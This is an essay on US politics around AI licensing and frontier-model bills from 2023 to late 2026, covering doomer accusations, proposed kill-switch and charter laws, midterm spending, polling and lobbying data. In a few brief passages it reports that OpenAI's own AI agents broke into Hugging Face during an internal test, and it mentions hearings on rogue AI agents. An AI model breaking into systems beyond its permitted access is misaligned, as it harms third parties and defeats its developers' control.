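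Palladium's essayist, writing as an outsider, blamed the warnings. He argued that the "doomers" had inspired software entrepreneurs to found OpenAI by persuading them that AI would be supremely powerful, and were now repeating the mistake with governments. Transformer agreed that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence helped motivate OpenAI's founders, but drew nearly the opposite lesson, that advocates should talk to many more people.

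Safety groups had plenty of public unease to draw on. In an NBC News poll, voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than they viewed the immigration agency ICE. But a San Francisco protest that March against the race to build more powerful AI attracted a couple of hundred people at most. The following month someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and posted in an online forum run by PauseAI, which condemned the attack.

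Humans First, a newer advocacy group, started with concerns people already had, such as losing their jobs. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," said Alex McCoy, who leads its work with the left. Safety advocates had long feared that such concerns would push catastrophic risk out of legislation, and the Manhattan primary gave that fear some support. In April Bores proposed a tax on AI use and on shares in frontier AI companies to fund direct payments to the public as AI displaced workers. Lasher, who beat him, promised national wage insurance and a halt to data centre construction.

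## The return of federal approval and shutdown bills in late 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which gave AI safety advocates an example of the kind of event they had warned about in 2023, before any had happened. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk broadly agreed.

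Critics repeated nearly all the accusations of the previous three years, now with the president's help. If those accusations had kept Congress from regulating frontier AI, they should have worked again. This test is imperfect, because "doomer" is probably a more effective insult for someone predicting a disaster than for someone describing a break-in that has already happened.

### The accusations return

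David Sacks had left the White House by August 2026 but still had influence there. That month he attacked a proposal for a "FINRA for AI", named after the body through which the American securities industry regulates stockbrokers. He said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, were behind it. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He expected models to wait in line for tests and approval while China moved ahead, and predicted "pure regulatory capture".

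The complaint about queues is a fair objection to any system of prior approval. Unlike most medicines, a language model might be obsolete after years in review. Sacks had made the same charge of regulatory capture in October 2025. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV* that Amodei again pointed to the exemptions for smaller firms in the rules that Anthropic supported.

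Sacks's criticism became more personal after Coxon resigned. He told CBS News that Amodei should explain how Anthropic would make advanced AI safe or "step aside and let someone else lead it", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. He called the fears "a panic" and said that political actors had reason to encourage them before an election. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he preferred product liability to an approval regime. He also argued, correctly, that companies did not need Washington's permission to slow down. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't, which is the usual reason for wanting a common rule.

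President Trump wrote on 14 September that talk of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and compared it to the investigations of his ties to Russia. In the same post, linked in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump thought regulation might ruin the leading companies, while Sacks thought it would make them unassailable, and the same law could not do both.

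Vice President JD Vance returned to the regulatory capture argument he had made in Paris in 2025. Dossier, a newsletter fiercely hostile to AI safety advocates, reports that he asked why the largest companies were begging for regulation and suggested their campaign might be a "Trojan horse". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to Texas Public Radio. In 2023, attacks on effective altruism had come mainly from journalists, academics and investors.

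Dossier also shows how broadly the word "doomer" had come to be used. It applies the word to Coxon, Amodei, the safety groups and their donors, and claims that they wanted "an AI cartel" to control the technology. It presents Altman as their partner in a planned duopoly, although the board members who dismissed him were the ones the same circles had called doomers in 2023. Part of the worry is reasonable, because if the leading companies agree to slow down, they are restricting supply, which competition law is partly meant to prevent. But a cartel needs to keep its rivals out, and the newsletter doesn't discuss the two things that determine whether a given law would do so, which are its exemptions and who makes the decisions.

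### Who still got a meeting

MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, fits the word "doomer" better than almost any other group. Its president, Nate Soares, says he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In September, about six members of Congress came to a Washington meeting he had arranged with one, and they asked questions such as "How much time do we have?" Zvi Mowshowitz relays this on his Substack, thezvi, and also writes that Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had become worried about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

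A Senate homeland security subcommittee then held a hearing on rogue AI agents. One observer, quoted on thezvi, thought that all the senators present wanted new legislation and much tougher liability for AI developers. One senator asked whether Congress should outlaw recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design more capable successors. Mowshowitz and the observer sympathise with the safety groups, and senators who attend a hearing on rogue AI are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. Even so, the subcommittee heard from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, despite his reputation for forecasting human extinction.

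Ted Cruz's part was more surprising. Two years after accusing RAND of helping the Biden administration censor Americans, he was negotiating an AI bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz said they were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block the release of some models, though companies could challenge the decision in court. Reuters got these terms from two Senate aides and other unnamed people. The senators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have. Cruz may never have agreed to the blocking power, but he was now working on much the same dangers that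 Alstott had described to Cruz's colleagues in 2023, in testimony Cruz had used as evidence against RAND.

None of this led to a quick vote. Solender reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

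### From court orders to charters

None of the main proposals had become law by 1 December 2026. They are easiest to compare by what each would let the government do to stop a model.

| Proposal | Status | Whom it would cover | Power over a model | Prior permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft shared with members of Congress | The largest developers, by training scale and by revenue or research spending | The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt it | No |
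| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House; one sponsor is rewriting it | Frontier developers | The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict it in an emergency | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year | The Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown | No |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 | Systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | The developer could not deploy it without taking part in federal tests | Not quite |
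| National AI Charter Act | Framework, not yet a bill | Every AI company | The government could refuse the company a charter or the model a release | Yes |

Anthropic's draft gives the government the weakest power to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says covered companies would test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review each company regularly and have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent danger. In the framework behind the draft, Anthropic limited the rules to developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

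Under the draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk that it would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model. The company could presumably keep selling the model while the judge decided, unless the court issued an interim order. It would not have to wait for approval as it would under a licence, so the draft contains no queue of the kind Sacks described.

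Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order against a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The order would not need a judge's approval, and it could halt a model that a company was still developing or using internally. Obernolte had called frontier licences "the wrong path" in 2024, and his bill is consistent with that because it does not require developers to get approval in advance.

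Ted Lieu's position changed more. In 2024 he had wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Homeland Security Department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other officials. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

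Those fines would weigh much more heavily on smaller companies. A developer that earned $500 million a year from a system would take in about $1.4 million a day, so a daily fine of $20 million would cost it about two weeks' revenue for each day it refused to comply. Anthropic was on course for about $65 billion a year, or $178 million a day, so the same fine would take about 11 per cent of its daily revenue. The fine alone would not force the largest companies to obey, though they might also fear the courts and their customers.

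The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill. The act covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing, but the break-in began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, by contrast, extend to internal use.

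Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had sponsored the licensing framework of 2023, were pressing for less than a licence. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit systems above its computing threshold to a testing programme at the Energy Department. Anyone who deployed such a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. This comes close to a licence because companies must take part in the programme before release, but the bill does not give the department a general power to reject a system that tests badly.

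In September 2026 the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote. Solender reports that they wrote that the attacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". They had been arguing for binding rules for three years, and the incidents gave them better evidence. By then they no longer proposed the permit they had announced in 2023.

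### Jayapal's charters

On 1 October, Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released the framework for her National AI Charter Act. It proposes full licensing and goes well beyond what Altman described in 2023. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes two separate kinds of permission. A company would need a charter to operate and would have to renew it every ten years. Any high-risk system would also have to pass tests in an isolated government facility and win federal approval before release. Federal inspectors could also trigger a shutdown directly.

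A new authority would grant charters to companies worth less than $1 billion, but larger ones would need approval from Congress. That approval could be very hard to get, since Congress had not managed to pass a general AI law. Unless existing companies received charters automatically, OpenAI could have to stop work if the Senate did not vote on its charter in time.

The framework would not exempt small companies, so the argument that licences shut out start-ups applies fully to it. Jayapal tried to deal with monopoly by barring companies from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, and from entering exclusive bundling deals. These rules might help a start-up that depended on a rival for computing power, but the start-up would still have to pay for its charter. The framework also does not define "AI company". Executives would have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of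 perjury, a requirement much like the one Scott Wiener had dropped from SB 1047.

Jayapal's main concerns were monopoly and workers' rights. In 2021 she had introduced a bill to stop dominant online platforms from owning businesses that created conflicts of interest, and her AI framework would put a union representative on every company's board. Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework and compared AI companies to banks, drug makers and nuclear operators. Licensing now had a sponsor whose politics owed little to effective altruism, the movement that critics blamed for the idea, so attacks on effective altruists would not address most of her proposal.

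Casar and Bernie Sanders went further in September, introducing a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring. Jayapal's framework was more permissive, since a licensing agency could approve some applicants.

Only the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill had sponsors from both parties, and all three stopped short of requiring a licence. Progressives sponsored the charter framework and the ban. One would expect this pattern if many Republicans had come to accept that frontier AI was dangerous but still disliked requiring government permission.

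### How the AI-funded campaigns fared

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They took at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026).

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that had helped defeat Alex Bores in June, still had a high win rate. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* counts 41 winners among the network's 48 candidates, with two races undecided. Public First, the pro-regulation network that Anthropic helped fund, had 10 winners out of 17.

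| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter rules for AI |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Less than a week before the election, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

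The largest exception was in South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million to support Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The network also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but supported state AI rules that the network's donors opposed.

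Its backers were becoming uneasy before the vote. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation after employees protested, and Ron Conway said he would not give again. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

The November results should have made state legislators less afraid to sponsor frontier AI bills than they were after Bores lost. Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel, who had championed AI regulation in Colorado's legislature, both won House seats with Public First's help. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told reporters that members would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending.

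### What voters were asked

In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The question combined AI with data centres, so the answers cannot show which one voters had in mind. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes it as a question about "AI data centers", which would make it mostly about the buildings.

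A voter can also call several issues a major factor. AI was not among the six choices when the same poll asked for the country's most important issue. The economy came first with 39 per cent and the state of democracy second with 33 per cent, according to a summary in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026). In an earlier poll, conducted by NBC in October, 3 per cent of voters chose AI data centres as the most important issue.

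In September, the Democratic pollster David Shor similarly reported that 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and that large majorities in both parties wanted the government to act immediately, even after reading about the risk from China. But AI ranked only 22nd among the 39 issues he tested, about level with crime, so voters may sincerely fear AI and still vote on other issues, such as grocery prices.

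The local results were more one-sided. Voters in ten states considered 41 measures on data centres, most of which would ban, delay or restrict construction, and sided against the industry on all but one or two, depending on the count. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

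But even the data centre vote was hard to separate from other issues. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", driven largely by the economy. Reason notes that Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because Republican candidates had also turned against data centres.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published had records in favour of accelerating AI. But Republicans were losing all over the country, and on average they leaned towards acceleration on data centres, so most lists of defeated Republicans would look similar. The article's less prominent comparison of the two parties is more informative. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, and the parties' averages were close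 on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. A member's party predicted their position only on data centres. A voter who wanted stricter rules for frontier models could not have got them simply by choosing a Democrat over a Republican.

### Why a moratorium is not a licence

Suppose a town in Ohio votes to stop a data centre because residents expect higher electricity bills. The company can build in another state, train the same model there and release it without asking anyone. A federal licence would require the company to show that its model could not help someone make a biological weapon, but it would do nothing about the town's electricity bills. The residents have no particular reason to want a licensing agency, and might even resent one if federal approval made the data centre look safe.

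Testing models for dangerous abilities would not prevent job losses either, since a model can pass every test and still replace workers. Shor found that 80 per cent of voters expected AI to cause widespread job losses within ten years. Jayapal addressed this concern by adding rules on pay, union recognition and payments to the public, which is one reason her framework is much broader than earlier licensing proposals.

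Some candidates campaigned on AI safety itself, and the best known of them, Wiener, did not ask for licences either. Crowell & Moring lists his plans for Congress as transparency, independently verified safety standards, fines and protection for whistleblowers. These resemble the laws he worked on in California.

The election changed who could put a bill to a vote. On 18 November, House Democrats chose Lieu as their caucus chair, the fourth-highest post in their leadership, and he wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new members arrived in January. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its leaders. They seem to have had little concern about using the word "safety", which the Trump administration had removed from the name of its AI institute the year before.

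Most bills still needed 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats had won, and the signature of a president who called the danger a hoax. Meanwhile, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. Her version would also widen incident reporting and set new disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues. Neither version, as described that month, would require developers to seek approval.

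## Other explanations for the loss of support for licensing

By late 2026 members of Congress were much more worried about AI than they had been in 2023, but most still avoided licences. Attacks on safety advocates are only one possible reason. Congress rarely passes AI bills of any kind, companies hired thousands of lobbyists while it was considering AI rules, and opponents argued that licences would help China and cripple open-weight models. Voters might also have turned against regulation.

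### Nearly every AI bill failed

Members of Congress introduced 171 AI bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Those two years cover almost all of the 118th Congress, which ended in January 2025. Four AI bills passed both chambers in 2024, about 1 per cent of the 392 introduced over the two years. That figure leaves out any bills that passed in 2023, each of which would add only about a quarter of a percentage point.

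Stanford HAI counts any bill that contains the words "artificial intelligence", so many of the 392 probably had little to do with frontier models. Its count also misses measures that Congress includes in larger laws, such as the annual defence bill. If ten AI measures had become law that way, the share enacted would still have been under 4 per cent.

A smaller dataset by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin covers 150 federal AI bills from 2017 to August 2025. Three passed, none of them on AI safety, and 89 stalled in committee. The researchers did not group the bills by Congress. They report that Congress passed or rejected 4.23 per cent of the AI bills, compared with 6.25 per cent of bills on all subjects. The first of these main figures is doubtful, because their own counts give four bills out of 150, or 2.7 per cent. AI bills seem to have done worse than others on either figure, though most bills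 on any subject fail.

The researchers also found that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. This result could be due to chance, because they tested twelve factors. Even if none had any effect, there would be a roughly 46 per cent chance that at least one would look significant by accident. If the finding is real, it would be discouraging for a bill like Mitt Romney's, which had five sponsors.

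With a base rate this low, the failure of a licensing bill is very weak evidence for any particular cause. Suppose the bill had a 1 per cent chance of passing, and attacks on safety advocates cut that to half a per cent. Its chance of failing would rise only from 99 to 99.5 per cent. The same problem applies to explanations that blame lobbyists.

The base rate does not explain why so few members sponsored licensing bills. Introducing a bill is easy, and members were introducing far more AI bills than the 88 that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) counted for 2022. Yet Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley did not turn their framework into a bill, and Romney's group waited until the last days of the session to introduce one.

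State legislatures passed 131 AI laws in 2024, up from 49 the year before. *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, a study of 1,419 state bills by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, found that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act may therefore have passed partly because they went through state legislatures, and not only because they required less than a licence.

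### What the lobbying figures count

The boom in AI lobbying began in 2023, the year Altman proposed licences. Henshall reported that OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, found 158 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022 and 451 in 2023. *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) reports that OpenSecrets counted 648 in 2024, but mistakenly gives the increase as 141 per cent instead of just over 40 per cent.

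According to *AI Lobby Expands*, OpenSecrets searched lobbyists' disclosure forms for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". Public Citizen, which wants stricter AI rules, reported higher figures in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* because it also searched for subjects such as self-driving cars and facial recognition. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) updated Public Citizen's work and added data centres.

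| Count | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations (OpenSecrets) | 158 | 451 to 460, depending on the report | 648 |
| Organisations (Public Citizen) | 272 | 566 | – |
| Pairs of lobbyist and client (Public Citizen) | 1,552 | 3,410 | – |
| Individual lobbyists (Tanglis and O'Grady) | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 |

Public Citizen reached the figure of 3,410 by counting each lobbyist once per client, so someone who worked for both Apple and Oracle counts twice. There were 2,136 individual lobbyists.

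None of these counts separates supporters of licensing from opponents. Microsoft, which backed licences, hired 60 of the lobbyists in Public Citizen's 2023 count. Only the Chamber of Commerce and Intuit, a maker of tax software, hired more. Technology clients made up about a fifth of the total and advocacy groups an eighth. Still, 85 per cent of the lobbyists worked for companies or business groups, which also had far more money. Groups concerned with AI governance typically spent in the low six figures or less, while Microsoft spent $10.1 million on all issues in 2025, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*.

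The prospect of regulation also attracts lobbyists. The number who lobbied the White House about AI rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth, while officials were writing and then carrying out Biden's executive order. Lobbying kept growing after licensing lost most of its support. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 3,570 AI lobbyists in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

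They write that the surge has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but Congress was passing very few AI laws before the surge. Stanford HAI counts 23 from 2016 to 2023, about three a year, and four in 2024. Lobbyists may have prevented an increase, but that is much harder to show.

### How companies influenced the agenda

Lobbyists can stop a bill by persuading legislators not to consider it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

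The experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and remedies officials consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9.

Agenda-setting fits the history of licensing well, since the Senate's road map left licences out before anyone had voted on them. The experts said that companies warned officials about an "AI arms race" with China and promoted their own voluntary commitments as a model for regulation. However, the experts chose their answers from a list, and the researchers recruited some of them through personal contacts. The study is good evidence that informed people thought companies were influencing the agenda, but it cannot measure how much the companies changed it.

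Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Those who worried about capture mostly expected weak rules or none, whereas Marc Andreessen and Ted Cruz had accused large companies of wanting strict ones. The use of regulation to hold back competitors came up in only three interviews. One economist said the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The lead author worked at RAND, which funded the study with gifts from supporters, so RAND's critics might discount these findings.

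A former congressional staffer said that extra technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to choose the "most extreme" forms of regulation. This is some evidence against the theory that outside fellows pushed Congress towards licences.

Another expert called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence". Trade groups are one place where companies form a consensus, but the Software Alliance's members were divided on licensing. OpenAI and Microsoft had supported licences, while IBM opposed them. The group's top lobbyist, Craig Albright, said that Congress was eager to learn about AI and that "we are pushing on an open door", according to ABC News. But such a group is most likely to lobby for things its members agree on, so lawmakers who relied on its briefings might never have heard that two of its largest members wanted a licensing agency.

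For comparison, India's government dropped a requirement for companies to get approval before launching new AI models in March 2024, less than a month after announcing it. Stanford HAI attributes the reversal to a backlash from entrepreneurs and investors. That backlash is very unlikely to have been about effective altruists, since the government itself had announced the requirement.

### China and open-weight models

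In 2023 both supporters and opponents of licensing cited China. By early 2024 companies were regularly using China as an argument against regulation, according to the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues. Companies also opposed rules for open-source models, arguing that open source was "an engine of economic growth".

The open-weight argument gained official support in July 2024, when the Commerce Department recommended monitoring open models for risks instead of restricting them. Biden had requested the department's report in his executive order. Its conclusion is harder to dismiss than Meta's because Biden's officials had no models to release and were not hostile to AI safety.

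Technology companies also lobbied on open models in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). The industry's lobbying spending on all issues rose from $68 million to $85.6 million that year. With Trump back in office, Axios expected attention to shift to "how to win the global tech race".

On 20 January 2025, two days before Axios published that article, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. Many investors had thought American companies were further ahead. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

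R1 strengthened the argument about delay. A two-month wait for a licence would use up a sixth of American developers' lead if they were a year ahead, but two-thirds of it if they were three months ahead.

R1 also made it easier for people who worried about China to defend open models. They could now argue that if the United States restricted its open models, developers in other countries would build on Chinese ones.

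But R1 came too late to explain why licensing first lost support. Jay Obernolte had rejected frontier licences nine months earlier, and Romney's bill had already expired. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on the day DeepSeek released R1, so he was almost certainly not responding to it.

R1 is a better explanation of why licensing did not recover in 2025. The CSIS think tank paper *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the administration's deregulation as part of an effort to win the AI race, particularly against China. According to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), the White House's desire to see OpenAI and Anthropic succeed "largely drowned out" discussion of how to regulate them.

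Competition with China is not a conclusive argument against licences. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reports that some analysts consider the choice between regulation and innovation a false dichotomy. DeepSeek developed R1 even though China had required many public chatbots to undergo a security assessment since August 2023. Hawley responded to R1 within ten days by introducing a bill to cut American AI off from China, and in September he and Blumenthal still proposed mandatory testing of frontier models.

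### Did voters turn against regulation?

Polls give little sign that Americans became less concerned about AI. Pew Research Center's summer surveys found that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about it in 2023, 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. In the 2024 survey, 58 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

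People can be concerned about AI without wanting licences. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues could cite majority support for requiring government approval before AI systems were released. The 2024 poll that a critic of SB 1047 helped write and YouGov's 2025 California survey found support for weaker kinds of regulation. The polls' questions differ too much to show a trend in support for licences, but the answers don't suggest a collapse.

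Members of Congress could ignore these majorities because few people chose candidates based on AI policy, as polls in 2026 confirmed. IBM or a start-up investor had much more at stake in a licensing bill than a voter who told a pollster that requiring approval sounded sensible, and was much more likely to notice how a senator handled the bill.

### Who changed position

If licensing lost support because its backers changed their minds, some of them would probably have said so. The table covers six senators and three companies prominent in the debate.

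| | Position in 2023 | Position by the end of 2024 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal | For; co-wrote the licensing framework | No public reversal, but no licensing bill | None known |
| Josh Hawley | For; co-wrote the licensing framework | No public reversal, but no licensing bill | Complained in 2023 that "nothing is advancing" |
| Lindsey Graham | For a new AI agency and licences for large digital platforms | No public reversal | None known |
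| Elizabeth Warren | For licences for large digital platforms | No public reversal | None known |
| Mitt Romney | Alarmed, but had not proposed a licence | For; introduced a bill with a narrow licence | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats |
| Ted Cruz | Against AI regulation | Against | Regulatory capture, China and censorship |
| OpenAI | For; Altman proposed it | No public reversal; backed a federal testing centre with no power to license | None known; in 2025 Altman doubted that slow rules could keep up |
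| Microsoft | For | No public reversal; backed other AI bills | None known |
| Anthropic | Against, according to its co-founder Jack Clark | Had not taken up licensing; cautiously supported SB 1047 | Clark said licensing "looks like picking winners" |

None of the nine appears to have moved publicly from support to opposition. Romney made the clearest move, and it was towards licensing.

The companies that had supported licences endorsed milder bills. Microsoft, for example, backed the CREATE AI Act, which would support the benchmarking of AI systems. A company can consistently support both licences and better benchmarks. But congressional staff notice which bills a company works to pass, and by late 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft were publicly supporting bills that would not require anyone's permission to release a model.

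Much of the loss was therefore a failure to win new supporters. Licensing needed support from undecided members of Congress, including those on the House task force that Obernolte and Ted Lieu led, and too few of them backed it.

### What stated reasons can hide

Most of the supporters in the table gave no public explanation. Senators do not have to issue a statement when they stop promoting an idea or decide against co-sponsoring a colleague's bill.

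Cruz gave more reasons than anyone else, but he was against AI regulation throughout, so the ones he added later cannot explain his position.

An honest explanation can leave out the effect of a damaged reputation. Suppose a Senate aide reads about Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND and invites an IBM executive to a briefing instead of someone from RAND. The senator later says, truthfully, that nobody has shown him a specific threat. He may never learn that the attacks on RAND affected what he heard.

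A lawmaker's silence about effective altruism does not show whether the backlash or industry lobbying influenced him. His public statements would be the same if his aide had never heard of Open Philanthropy and had only met IBM's lobbyists. People can also damage the standing of safety advocates without mentioning their donors. One expert told Wei and colleagues that executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as "old" and claimed that people who actually built AI were not afraid of it.

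Records from inside congressional offices would help show whether reputation mattered. If it did, witness lists should show fewer people from RAND, CSET and similar groups after October 2023, but still include supporters of strict rules who had no link to Open Philanthropy. Emails and calendars would be better evidence than witness lists but are harder to get. The Washington Examiner used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain papers on Jason Matheny's time in the White House, but that law does not apply to Congress.
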